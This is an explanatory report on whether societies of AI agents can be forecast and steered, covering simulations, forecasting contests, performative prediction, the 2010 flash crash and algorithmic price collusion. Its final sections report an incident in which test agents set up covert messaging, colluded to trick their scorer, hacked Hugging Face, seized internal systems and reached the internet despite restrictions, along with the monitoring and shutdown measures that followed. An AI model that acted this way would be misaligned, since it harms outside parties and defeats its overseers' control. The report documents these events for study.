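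Flint Ashery and colleagues answered in their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025). When they asked the models about the game, every model responded that it was playing against a single opponent, which is not how the published naming games work. If agents simply kept the first word that worked, different pairs would settle on different words and the population would never agree. A model that was only reproducing a remembered outcome would have no reason to abandon an established convention when a minority challenged it. Some populations of Llama 3.1 agents even switched conventions without any committed minority.

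This is a good answer to the claim that agents merely follow a script, but it does less to rule out that they agree partly because they share preferences from training. Bin Tareaf found that some models matched from the first meeting, always on the first name in the list. When he gave each agent the list in a different order, those models needed 75 to 129 meetings instead of 50 or fewer, but they still settled on the same name as one another. Flint Ashery and colleagues had shuffled their lists from the start, so their result does not depend on list order. In most of Bin Tareaf's models, though, agreement seems to come from both negotiation and a shared preference for certain names.

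The source of the agreement may not matter much to someone forecasting AI societies, because the city's lending agents would also have read about lending and would bring whatever habits they had learned from it. But it matters a great deal to anyone who treats the agents as stand-ins for people.

### From simulated towns to real societies

The agents are poor stand-ins for people. Bin Tareaf compared 12 models with published results from human experiments, over 9,115 runs. In one game, four players repeatedly decide how much to pay into a common pool. Eight of the 11 models with enough data began close to the human level, but none ended there. People tend to give less as the game goes on, but seven of the models gave more. Human groups contribute more when players can pay to fine one another, but this option reduced final contributions in four of nine models. A government that tested fines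 on these agents could have wrongly concluded that fining people would make them contribute less.

Trivial details of the set-up can also change the result, as they did when Ye and colleagues reworded agents' personalities. In one of Bin Tareaf's models, listing the same two options in the opposite order cut cooperation by 58 percentage points. Other researchers often can't check for such effects. Downes and colleagues reviewed 28 published simulations, and none fully described how it prompted its main language model and turned the answers into actions. One person scored the simulations, so the exact proportions are uncertain. The towns' builders did publish their prompts and logs.

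Bin Tareaf's models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, and his human benchmarks come mostly from students in rich Western countries. Larger models might behave more like people, or less. Even if they behave less like people, simulated towns could still be useful to study because their agents are real AI agents, though the towns are not real societies. The towns are more relevant to how AI lending agents would treat one another than to how human shopkeepers would respond.

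The simulated towns left out most of what could stabilise or wreck an AI society. They had no courts that could seize an owner's money, no customers who could leave, and no engineers who replaced the agents every few months. They were also tiny, and larger populations were more predictable in the group-size experiments, so a town of ten may make AI societies look more erratic than they would be. But a real city would have far more ways for one failure to cause another, which would make it less predictable, and no experiment has yet shown which effect is stronger.

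A researcher can run a simulated town 21 times and find that 8 runs end in collapse. That is a forecast of a kind, which an insurer covering many similar towns could use. But a city has only one future, so its officials would know the odds of collapse without knowing whether their own city would collapse. They could still act on the cause, as Hyland-Wood and colleagues did when they found agents dying with unspent credits. Those researchers, however, had the logs of every earlier collapse and could restart the simulation with a new rule.

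## How far ahead can social outcomes be forecast, and does AI help?

Nobody can restart a real city from an earlier day to see whether it would turn out the same way, but researchers have done something close to this with people in an online market for songs.

### Eight markets with the same songs

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) let 14,341 participants listen to songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants chose without seeing anyone else's choices. The others were divided into eight groups and saw how often earlier participants in their own group had downloaded each song. All eight groups had the same 48 songs and none could see another group's choices, so each was a separate run from the same starting point.

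Different songs became hits in different groups. One song ranked 26th when people chose independently, but first in one group and 40th in another. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could finish at almost any rank. When the researchers made earlier downloads more prominent, success became more unequal and less predictable.

A record company with a perfect measure of each song's quality could have predicted that a few songs would get far more downloads than the rest, and that the worst songs would probably not be among them, but not which song would get the most. But listeners lost only a few minutes on a bad choice, so the experiment may exaggerate how arbitrary the outcome would be in lending, where mistakes cost money.

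### Predicting individual lives

Detailed records of people's lives do not make them easy to predict either. The Fragile Families Challenge used a study that had followed several thousand American children from birth and collected almost 13,000 pieces of information on each family by the time the child was nine. Teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been through an eviction or a layoff. The organisers gave them some families' outcomes to train their models on and kept the rest secret for scoring. According to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, 160 teams took part. Some built their models on theory and earlier research, while others started with as many variables as they could.

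The results, published in 2020, were poor. The best models explained about a fifth of the variation in grades and material hardship, and about a twentieth in the other four outcomes. They did little better than a simple model with four variables.

A model that explains a twentieth of the variation in evictions is only slightly better than giving every family the same chance of eviction. About 6% of the families in the training data had been evicted, so predicting "no eviction" for everyone would have been right about 94% of the time. A better measure than accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), where 0 is perfect. Giving every family a 6% chance scores 0.056, and a model that explains a twentieth of the variation scores 0.054.

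The teams in the Challenge did not have today's machine learning models, which might find patterns they missed but could not recover events that the surveys never recorded. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 families from the underlying study to learn why prediction had failed, and suggest in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* that the causes they found may apply broadly. Failure to predict individual outcomes matters much less to a lender that only needs to know what share of its borrowers will default than to a borrower whom it turns down.

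### Forecasts made decades ago

Few researchers have tested forecasts over decades, because a test started today would take decades to produce a result. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* criticises the debate because believers in long-range forecasting tend to list a few old predictions that came true, and sceptics a few that failed badly.

In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored judgements that forecasters had made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The questions were about things that rarely change, such as national borders and which countries have nuclear weapons, so predicting no change is usually right. If a border has a 0.5% chance of moving each year, it has an 88% chance of staying put for 25 years. Forecasters therefore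 show skill by identifying the few cases that will change.

Tetlock and colleagues found that specialists were better than generalists at identifying which countries would seek nuclear weapons, even 25 years ahead. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up to the study, calls this a surprise. Specialists had no advantage in forecasts about borders. Accuracy also fell faster as the forecast period lengthened on topics where expertise had not helped with shorter-range forecasts.

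They then asked how the scores would have changed if history had gone differently. The specialists' lead would have been larger if Iran had built a nuclear bomb before 2022, but a nuclear war before 2022 would have erased that lead. A 25-year record shows only one way history could have gone, and one event can change who appears to have been right.

Subject expertise did not give an overall advantage in a broader contest either. In 2022, 169 subject specialists and superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting contests) made predictions about risks such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI. The two groups did about equally well on the 38 questions settled by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

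### AI against the best human forecasters

AI forecasters are usually general language models with added software that guides them through research and combines several estimates. In October 2025 they were still less accurate than superforecasters. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the best model they tested, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, modestly worse than the superforecasters' score.

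By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically tied with superforecasters on ForecastBench, an ongoing forecasting test, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Half of the questions are generated from data series such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, and more often require judgement about one-off events. A system from the company Cassi AI was the first model to rank above the superforecasters' median on these market questions.

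Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024 and came from superforecasters who worked largely alone and seldom updated their answers. It adds that AI systems may simply copy the market prices they are shown, since GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with those prices. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but independent evidence supports its second point. In August, Dominus (2026) examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested. Of those with enough settled market questions, 442 did worse than the market price they had been given. None reliably beat it, though the Cassi system and the superforecasters' median came close.

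The newest comparison addresses the complaint about old human forecasts. In December, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported a contest between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a lead that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025 they had won by 20 points. The best individual forecasters are still human, since four of the ten professionals beat every AI system.

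AI forecasts well partly because it can do research. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) describes an AI forecaster that read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer one question. De Neufville, who works with the company behind the forecaster, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. For plain number series, though, the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) finds no good evidence that language models forecast more accurately than specialised statistical models. In one study it cites, researchers removed the language model from several forecasting systems, and accuracy stayed the same or improved. The city might do better to forecast its default rate with ordinary statistics and use a language model to watch for a new law that would make the forecast wrong.

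All these results concern the near future. The Cassi system is dated 10 May 2026, so by mid-July nobody could have checked its forecasts over more than about ten weeks. The strong AI forecasters are too new to have been tested over several years. Nobody has yet shown that AI can forecast social outcomes more than a few years ahead, and the best evidence that people can concerns one slow-moving subject.

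### What would happen if the city acted?

Steering also requires forecasting the effects of a decision, such as what would change if a council limited what its lending agent may do. These contests mostly leave out such forecasts. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on questions of the form "If A happens, how likely is B?" Experts Alexander spoke to in November thought AI was still worse at these questions than top superforecasters.

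Even a correct answer to such a question can mislead. Suppose 50 of 100 cities are in a slump. Of those, 40 limit lending, compared with 10 of the other 50. In the slump cities, 8% of loans default with the limit and 10% without it. Elsewhere the figures are 3% and 4%. The limit reduces defaults in both kinds of city. Yet cities with the limit average 7% and cities without it 5.2%, because slump cities have more defaults and are more likely to adopt the limit. A forecaster asked only "If a city limits lending, how many loans will default?" would correctly answer 7%, and the council might wrongly drop the plan.

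The remedy is to compare cities that are alike in everything else that matters. AI makes this easier, since it can work through hundreds of combinations of circumstances, too many for a human team. But Alexander knows of no study of how well this works. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are trying to measure it with Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations, because they can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows.

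### Can a society predict what it will discover?

AI progress itself has been unusually hard to forecast. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper gave a general reason to expect such failures. He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly affects the course of history, but that no society can scientifically predict its own future knowledge, because anyone who could state tomorrow's discovery today would already have made it. He concluded that nobody can predict the future course of history. Popper applied the argument to calculating machines as well as to scientists, so it would also apply to a better AI forecaster.

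Popper's argument is sound for the content of a discovery, but it doesn't rule out other forecasts. Someone who has no idea how to solve a mathematical problem can still predict that mathematicians will solve it within ten years. Popper accepted that social scientists could predict particular developments under particular conditions. The practical question is how well people predict the timing and effects of discoveries whose content they can't foresee.

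Recent forecasts of the timing of AI progress have been poor. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for AI solving a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set in mathematics, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them in September 2026. That summer, according to Alexander, top forecasters had still given AI a 5% chance of solving one within the year.

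Todd expected AI to reach 32% on the FrontierMath problems by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but their revenue had already reached $100 billion in July. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. The leaders of AI companies were generally a little too optimistic.

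One of Todd's explanations is that people extended trends as straight lines when the scores were growing by a constant factor. A score that starts at 3% and doubles every six months reaches 6% after six months and 96% after two and a half years. A forecaster who saw the first rise and expected three more points every six months would have predicted 18%. The mistake was avoidable, and Todd says his own forecasts improved once he corrected it. The misses are also less independent than they look, because nearly all depended on whether a recent acceleration would continue.

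Forecasts about society did better. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have little visible effect on economic output or employment by now. Popper's argument depends on discoveries changing history, and even astonishing discoveries can have little effect over a year or two, though the effect is much harder to ignore over decades. A forecaster in 1913 could have extended many social trends correctly and still known nothing about nuclear weapons.

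Researchers can now test a limited version of that forecaster. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a model with 7 billion parameters whose training text stops at 1913. The model assigned lower probability to the wording of accounts of later events than to that of earlier ones, whereas a modern model showed little difference. This confirms that the model lacked information about later events, but it doesn't measure how well the model could forecast them. Asking such models for the odds of particular changes after 1913 would be a fairer test, and would give AI a long-range forecasting record without a wait of decades.

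### Forecasts that change the outcome

Researchers call a prediction performative when people's response to it changes the outcome. A forecast of a housing slump can do this, and so can a bank's forecast of defaults, because it affects what borrowers pay and therefore how likely they are to default.

Suppose the bank charges a district 4% interest to cover its own costs, plus one percentage point for each point of predicted default. At 4% interest, 5% of borrowers would default. Each extra point of interest makes the loans harder to repay and adds *s* points to the default rate, so

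actual default rate = 5% + *s* × predicted default rate

A stable point is a prediction that comes true after the bank acts on it. Setting the predicted and actual default rates equal gives a stable point of 5%/(1 − *s*), or 10% when *s* is 0.5. If the bank predicts 10%, it charges 14%, and 10% of borrowers default.

The bank may not start there. Its first model, trained on data from when everyone paid 4% interest, predicts that 5% of borrowers will default. The bank charges 9%, and 7.5% default. It retrains the model on the new data, which raises the next prediction to 7.5%, and so on. The table shows successive predictions for a mild response (*s* = 0.5) and a strong one (*s* = 1.2). In the last column, the bank instead keeps interest fixed and gives advice and payment holidays to districts with high predicted defaults. Without help, 20% of borrowers would default, and each percentage point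 of predicted defaults brings enough help to cut that rate by 1.2 points.

| Model | Higher interest, mild response | Higher interest, strong response | Help for borrowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Second | 7.5% | 11.0% | 14.0% |
| Third | 8.8% | 18.2% | 3.2% |
| Fourth | 9.4% | 26.8% | 16.2% |
| Fifth | 9.7% | 37.2% | 0.6% |
| Sixth | 9.8% | 49.6% | 19.3% |

With the mild response, the distance from the stable point halves at each retraining, so the predictions settle. With the strong response, the predictions keep rising, because each increase in interest causes more defaults than the bank had allowed for. In practice, the bank would stop lending to the district. If a high forecast brings help instead of higher interest, the prediction is self-defeating. The stable point is then about 9.1%, but the bank overshoots it by more each time, because a high forecast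 brings so much help that defaults collapse, and the next forecast is so low that it brings almost no help.

In this example, retraining settles only if a one-point change in the prediction moves the outcome by less than one point, up or down. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved more generally that repeated retraining converges to a stable point if the measure of error is suitably well-behaved and people's behaviour responds weakly enough to the model.

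Slower updating fixes only one of the two failures. If each new prediction is the average of the last prediction and the latest default rate, the predictions under the help policy go from 5% to 9.5% to 9.05% and settle almost at once. Under the strong response to interest, they still diverge, but more slowly, and to stop this the bank would have to change how it uses the prediction.

A stable point is also not necessarily good. With the mild response, the model's prediction of 10% is exactly right, so an auditor comparing predictions with outcomes would find no fault. But the interest that the bank charges because of the prediction causes half of those defaults. The auditor would discover this only if the bank offered some borrowers a lower rate and compared the results.

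Some situations have more than one stable point. Suppose a district's default rate equals 4% plus a fifth of the predicted rate, but other lenders refuse to refinance anyone there when the prediction is above 10%, which adds ten percentage points. A first prediction of 8% then leads to a default rate of 5.6%, which settles at 5% as predictions are updated. A first prediction of 12% leads to 16.4%, which settles at 17.5%. Because the first forecast determines which stable point the district approaches, two forecasters who disagreed slightly about the same district could both find that events supported them.

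There is experimental evidence that false beliefs sometimes come true in this way. In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), researchers returned to the music market and reversed the popularity figures, so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real. But the very best songs recovered in the long run, so the market did not come to match the false ranking. Participants also downloaded fewer songs overall.

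### Save 2050

If forecasts can change outcomes, people might use them to steer society. *Save 2050* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a worldwide system in which any person or AI agent can register a prediction. Each prediction would state a date, a place, a probability and the conditions under which it applies. The system would link related predictions, so that a forecast about energy policy could change forecasts about prices and migration. It would also combine predictions in large simulations. People could then search the forecasts much as they search the internet.

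The proposal is a useful test of the view that AI will let people foresee and choose their long-run future, because Zhang and colleagues try to explain how this would work. They make a good case on cost, estimating that a high-quality AI forecast would cost about one dollar. But one of their example questions is what the weather and rush-hour traffic in Beijing will be like on the evening of 5 July 2050. That date is far beyond the prediction horizon for weather, and more forecasters would not help. The system could describe a typical July evening, and perhaps how a warmer climate or fewer cars would change it.

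Adding more forecasters can make a forecast worse. In Wilson's contest, a team of all 274 AI systems lost to the professionals by 12 points per question, while a team of the best ten nearly tied with them. Zhang and colleagues recognise that forecasters built on similar models make similar mistakes, and want to reward those whose forecasts differ from the rest. The system would also need a way to identify good forecasters, which is difficult when most of the outcomes won't be known until 2050.

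People also won't work hard today for a reward in 2050. At a discount rate of 5% a year, $100 paid in 24 years is worth about $31 now. Zhang and colleagues therefore propose a system modelled on futures markets, where traders settle gains and losses daily. Forecasters would receive interim scores based on early indicators and on how their predictions compared with other people's, and could sell their positions. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a futures price has to match the actual price when the contract expires, but nothing ties a prediction about 2050 to the truth in the meantime. Interim scores could therefore reward people for agreeing with one another even when they are wrong, much as the AI debaters became unanimous without becoming more accurate.

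Zhang and colleagues worry that a widely believed prediction of disaster might cause panic or resignation and so help bring the disaster about. They propose publishing several possible futures side by side and phrasing warnings conditionally, as in "If nobody acts, defaults will reach 17.5%." This is sensible, but it relies on conditional forecasts, the kind AI has done worst at. It also makes the most useful warnings, those people act on, impossible to score. If the city acts and defaults stay at 5%, nobody can tell whether the warning prevented a disaster or was a false alarm.

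Publishing several futures also leaves open who chooses between them. Zhang and colleagues say they mainly aim to predict the future rather than intervene in it, but they expect that a trusted system would guide people whether or not its builders wanted it to. They want that guidance to follow humanity's collective will, and warn that whoever ran the system could claim to speak for that will. Their safeguards include competing simulators, public audits and a right for users to leave with the data and start a rival system. They concede that nobody has governed anything like this, and that they do not yet know how to measure a collective will or check that the system represents it faithfully.

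Even on its own schedule, the full system would not have worldwide participation until 2041 at the earliest, at least 15 years into the plan. A narrower test could come sooner, in the first phase, which covers one or two subjects such as climate-related events over the next one to five years. If forecasters registered predictions for three years ahead and received interim scores along the way, researchers could check by 2030 whether the people with the best interim scores turned out to be right.

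## Has intervention worked where machines already decide?

People can sometimes steer automated systems without a long-range forecast. In an American futures market on 6 May 2010, a five-second trading pause ended a plunge that nobody had predicted or yet understood. Intervention has worked less well with the programs that set prices in shops and petrol stations, and with a large group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing in July 2026.

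### The crash of 6 May 2010

The fullest official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, by the staff of two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. Share prices had been falling all day because of fears about Greek debt. At 2.32 pm, an investment company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, that track the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The company left the sale to a program that aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

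High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon sold them on, often to one another. This created a reinforcing loop, because the selling program's target rose with the previous minute's trading volume. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the target for the next was about 900. If traders then doubled the volume by passing the same contracts back and forth, the target rose to about 1,800, although no new buyer had appeared.

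The price fell by about 3% between 2.41 and 2.44 pm, and then by another 1.7% in 15 seconds. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers halted trading in the contracts for five seconds, under a rule meant to prevent cascades of automatic orders. When trading resumed, buyers returned and the price began to recover.

Individual shares had no such pause, and their prices stayed distorted for longer. Many firms switched off their trading programs, which left some shares with almost no genuine offers to buy. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, some at a penny a share and others at $100,000. Most prices were back to normal by 3 pm, and the exchanges cancelled those trades. The contrast suggests that the pause helped, though the two markets differed in other ways and the fall in futures might have ended without it.

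The exchange had foreseen this kind of failure, but not when it would happen. Regulators took nearly five months to publish their explanation. In 2015, American prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty to related charges in 2016, but researchers still dispute how much his orders mattered. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, found that high-frequency traders had behaved during the crash much as they had on the three previous days. An inspector looking for a malfunctioning program might therefore have found none, as in the imaginary city's declining district.

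### Do circuit breakers work?

American markets already had circuit breakers in 2010, introduced after the crash of 1987. The lowest threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, and that rule did not apply after 2.30 pm. The Dow fell by about 9%, and the fall came after 2.30, so the breaker would not have halted trading even if the fall had been slightly larger.

Within weeks, regulators approved a five-minute pause for any large company's share that moved 10% in five minutes. In 2013 they began to replace this with a rule that nobody may trade a share outside a band around its recent average price. They also lowered the thresholds for halting the whole market. A fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 now stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day.

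The new rules also caused problems. On 24 August 2015, they triggered 1,278 trading pauses in 471 shares and funds, and the exchanges later changed how trading restarts after a pause.

The market-wide breaker got its first real test in March 2020, when fear of the pandemic triggered it four times. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the pauses had calmed the market, and found no sign that traders had rushed to sell as the market neared the threshold. The group's members run these markets, so they were partly judging their own work. The S&P 500 still ended the four days down 7.6%, 9.5%, 12.0% and 5.2%, and on three of them it closed below the level at which trading had stopped. A pause can keep selling from causing more selling, but investors in March 2020 also had good reason to think companies were worth less.

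A badly designed circuit breaker can make a fall worse. In January 2016, China introduced one that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market after a 7% fall. It closed the market on its first day and again three days later, less than half an hour after the opening. The authorities suspended it after four trading days. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues explain how this can happen in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024). As prices approach the threshold, investors who expect a closure want to sell before it traps them. China's two thresholds were only two percentage points apart.

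### Prices that rise without an agreement

Pricing algorithms work more slowly and may do harm without visibly failing. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues let simple programs compete as sellers. Each program learned by trial and error which price earned the most after each combination of recent prices. The programs could not send each other messages, and nobody had instructed them to cooperate.

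In the main experiment, each unit cost 1 to make. Ordinary competition would have produced a price of about 1.47, and a perfect cartel would have charged about 1.92. The programs settled between the two and typically captured 70% to 90% of the extra profit a cartel would have made. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price in response, and both then gradually returned to high prices.

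Even one round of such a price war can deter undercutting, because the seller loses more in that round than it gains by undercutting. With the demand in that experiment, a seller whose rival charges the cartel price can raise its profit by about 22% for one round by undercutting. If both then charge the competitive price for a round, the seller earns about 34% less than it would have earned by leaving its price alone.

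The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this. A shop that changed its price every hour would take 57 years to complete 500,000 rounds, although a company could train its program in a simulation first. Newer systems may need fewer rounds. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) that agents built on language models quickly arrived at high prices, and that harmless-looking phrases in their instructions affected how high the prices were. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes showed in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (2022) that the simpler programs can end up close to competitive prices if they are designed to also calculate what they would have earned at other prices.

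The best-known evidence from a real market comes from Germany, where petrol stations have had to report every price change to a public authority since 2013. Pricing software became widely available in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) inferred which stations used it from sudden changes in behaviour, such as reacting much faster to rivals. Stations that appeared to adopt the software raised their profit margins by about 9% on average, but only if they had competitors nearby. Where two stations competed, margins did not change if one adopted it and rose by 28% if both did.

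Better management alone does not easily explain this pattern, because software that only predicted demand well should also have helped stations without competitors. Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software, as one would expect if the programs were learning to avoid price wars. But the researchers could not examine the software, and they may have misidentified some of the stations that used it.

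If a station's margin was 8 cents a litre, a 28% increase in that margin would add about €1.12 to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank, which few drivers would notice.

### What courts and lawmakers can reach

Competition law mostly forbids agreements between companies, and high prices alone are usually legal, so prosecutors have a clear case when people agree to use algorithms to fix prices. In 2015, David Topkins, who sold posters online, pleaded guilty in the United States to doing this with competitors. But if two fuel stations' pricing programs each learn to avoid price wars because they reduce profits, there may be no agreement to prosecute.

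Most legal action so far has concerned competitors that use the same software. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, for using private data from competing landlords. In November 2025 the department proposed a settlement under which the software could no longer use competitors' current private data to recommend rents, and could be trained only on data at least a year old. RealPage did not admit wrongdoing. Also in 2025, a federal appeals court ruled that hotels in Las Vegas had not restrained trade merely by each licensing the same pricing software.

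Since December 2025, New York has barred landlords from setting rents with software that coordinates prices among them. California has banned the use of shared pricing algorithms as part of an anticompetitive agreement since January 2026, and made it easier to bring such cases to court. Neither law clearly covers rivals whose separate programs learn from public prices. Germany's competition authority has had a broader power since 2023. If it investigates a market and finds that competition persistently fails, it can order changes even if no company has broken the law.

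People can intervene against algorithmic pricing, but they do so slowly. ProPublica reported on RealPage's software in October 2022, three years before the proposed settlement. The settlement changes the data the software uses, which may or may not lower rents.

### The agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking ability of tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to work separately. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face.

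Many of these agents had tasks that may have been impossible. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' improvised message board were among those 198. The agents first asked one another for help, then went on to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, divide up work and run joint projects to trick the program that scored them. One agent handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to find something out for the group.

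The attack grew out of these projects. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked, because they believed it checked how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI's version did not check this, so even a successful attack could not have improved their scores.

Agents strongly influenced one another. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, and more than 90% quickly joined in. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. OpenAI described one agent that hesitated until another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which the first agent took as authorisation. Other agents refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data.

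In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) argue that well-behaved agents may not behave well as a group. The incident only partly supports this, because many of the agents were trying to cheat before they found the others. But it does show that a group can go much further than its members would alone. METR concluded that the agents reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached by itself.

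### Warnings that did not lead to a stop

OpenAI had several chances to intervene before the attack. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent use an earlier message board and reach the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to the hacking test. According to OpenAI's technical report, the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.

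A week later, the agents' activity crashed the internal service that carried their messages. Staff rebuilt the service, which also erased the message board, and restarted the tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found another way to leave messages. The board behaved rather like an attractor, a state that a system tends to return to after a disturbance. After the board was erased, the agents still had impossible tasks, a reason to cooperate and a shared service they could use to do so.

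OpenAI did not know about the attack on Hugging Face, so it did not stop it. Many agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face cut off the rest on 13 July. OpenAI's staff did not investigate until an alert on 19 July. By then, agents had also gained control of part of OpenAI's own research systems. On 20 July, 23 days after the June alert, staff linked the activity to Hugging Face and shut the test down.

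Outsiders can check only some of this. METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, and the agents often made mistakes. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how well the company's safeguards had worked, so the account of the warnings comes mostly from OpenAI itself.

### Pauses and a switch that failed

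By 25 July, OpenAI had understood what had happened and stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible, but four days later it found and shut down another version from the same family. It also paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release and kept its largest planned run on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

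OpenAI also extended its monitoring. It had closely watched only the work it considered highest-risk, and Hugging Face's chief executive told Fortune (2026) that tracking agents' logs was basic practice. The wider monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers. OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert about it is false. The company says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face, but it had refined them using what it learned from the incident.

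A better test came on 20 September, when an agent that should have had no internet access sent questions to a public chatbot. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for about two and a half hours more, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reports the failed shutdown. OpenAI paused training again. This was the first such escape it had disclosed since announcing its new safeguards in August, according to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026). Detection had improved from weeks to minutes, but the means of stopping the model had not kept up.

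The second pause ended on 1 October. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reported that the company could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, and that its most advanced training now ran without live internet access. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system that halts jobs also stops the models if the system itself breaks down. That would be a useful response to the September failure if it works as designed.

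The 35 seconds begin only once a person or program decides to intervene. If monitors again took 15 minutes to raise an alert and staff used their full 30 minutes to check it, the agent would have about 45 minutes to act first. In the June case, a faster switch would have made no difference, because nobody decided to use it. Even 35 seconds is more than twice as long as the final plunge of 2010. OpenAI says it eventually wants fully automatic shutdowns for the most severe problems, which would remove the wait for a human but would also act on false alarms. A false alarm could do much more harm in a system that people rely on every day than in a laboratory, where it wastes computing time.

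### Why a crash is easier to stop than a drift

A crash is easy to recognise because people can compare prices with those from a few minutes earlier, which also give a rough level to return to. A price that rose by 1% a month would never trigger a circuit breaker that stops trading after a 10% move in five minutes, even though the price would double in less than six years. After algorithms have set petrol prices for several years, nobody knows exactly what petrol would have cost without them, so a regulator has to estimate the damage before correcting it.

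The people involved also have different reasons to cooperate. Most traders want a market in which a sound company's shares don't sell for a penny. OpenAI gained nothing from having its agents attack another company. But each petrol station earns more as margins rise, and a station that returned to aggressive pricing could start a price war and lose money. Regulators who want to lower these margins have to overcome the companies that profit from them.

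How fast a failure unfolds matters less than who gains from it and whether anyone can see it. A bank that slowly loses money on bad loans has a strong reason to correct itself. Some fast failures also do damage that stopping them cannot repair. Exchanges could cancel the trades made at absurd prices in the 2010 flash crash, but nobody can make data secret again after agents have copied it.

The July incident involved a gradual drift in the agents' behaviour as well as a sudden failure. According to OpenAI, during one of the training runs that led to the model responsible, agents increasingly probed for hidden files and ways around their limits. Some of this cheating earned high scores, so training reinforced it. OpenAI could shut down the agents within hours once it understood the problem, but changing what training rewards takes longer. The company is now trying to reward models for recognising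 that a task is impossible and stopping.

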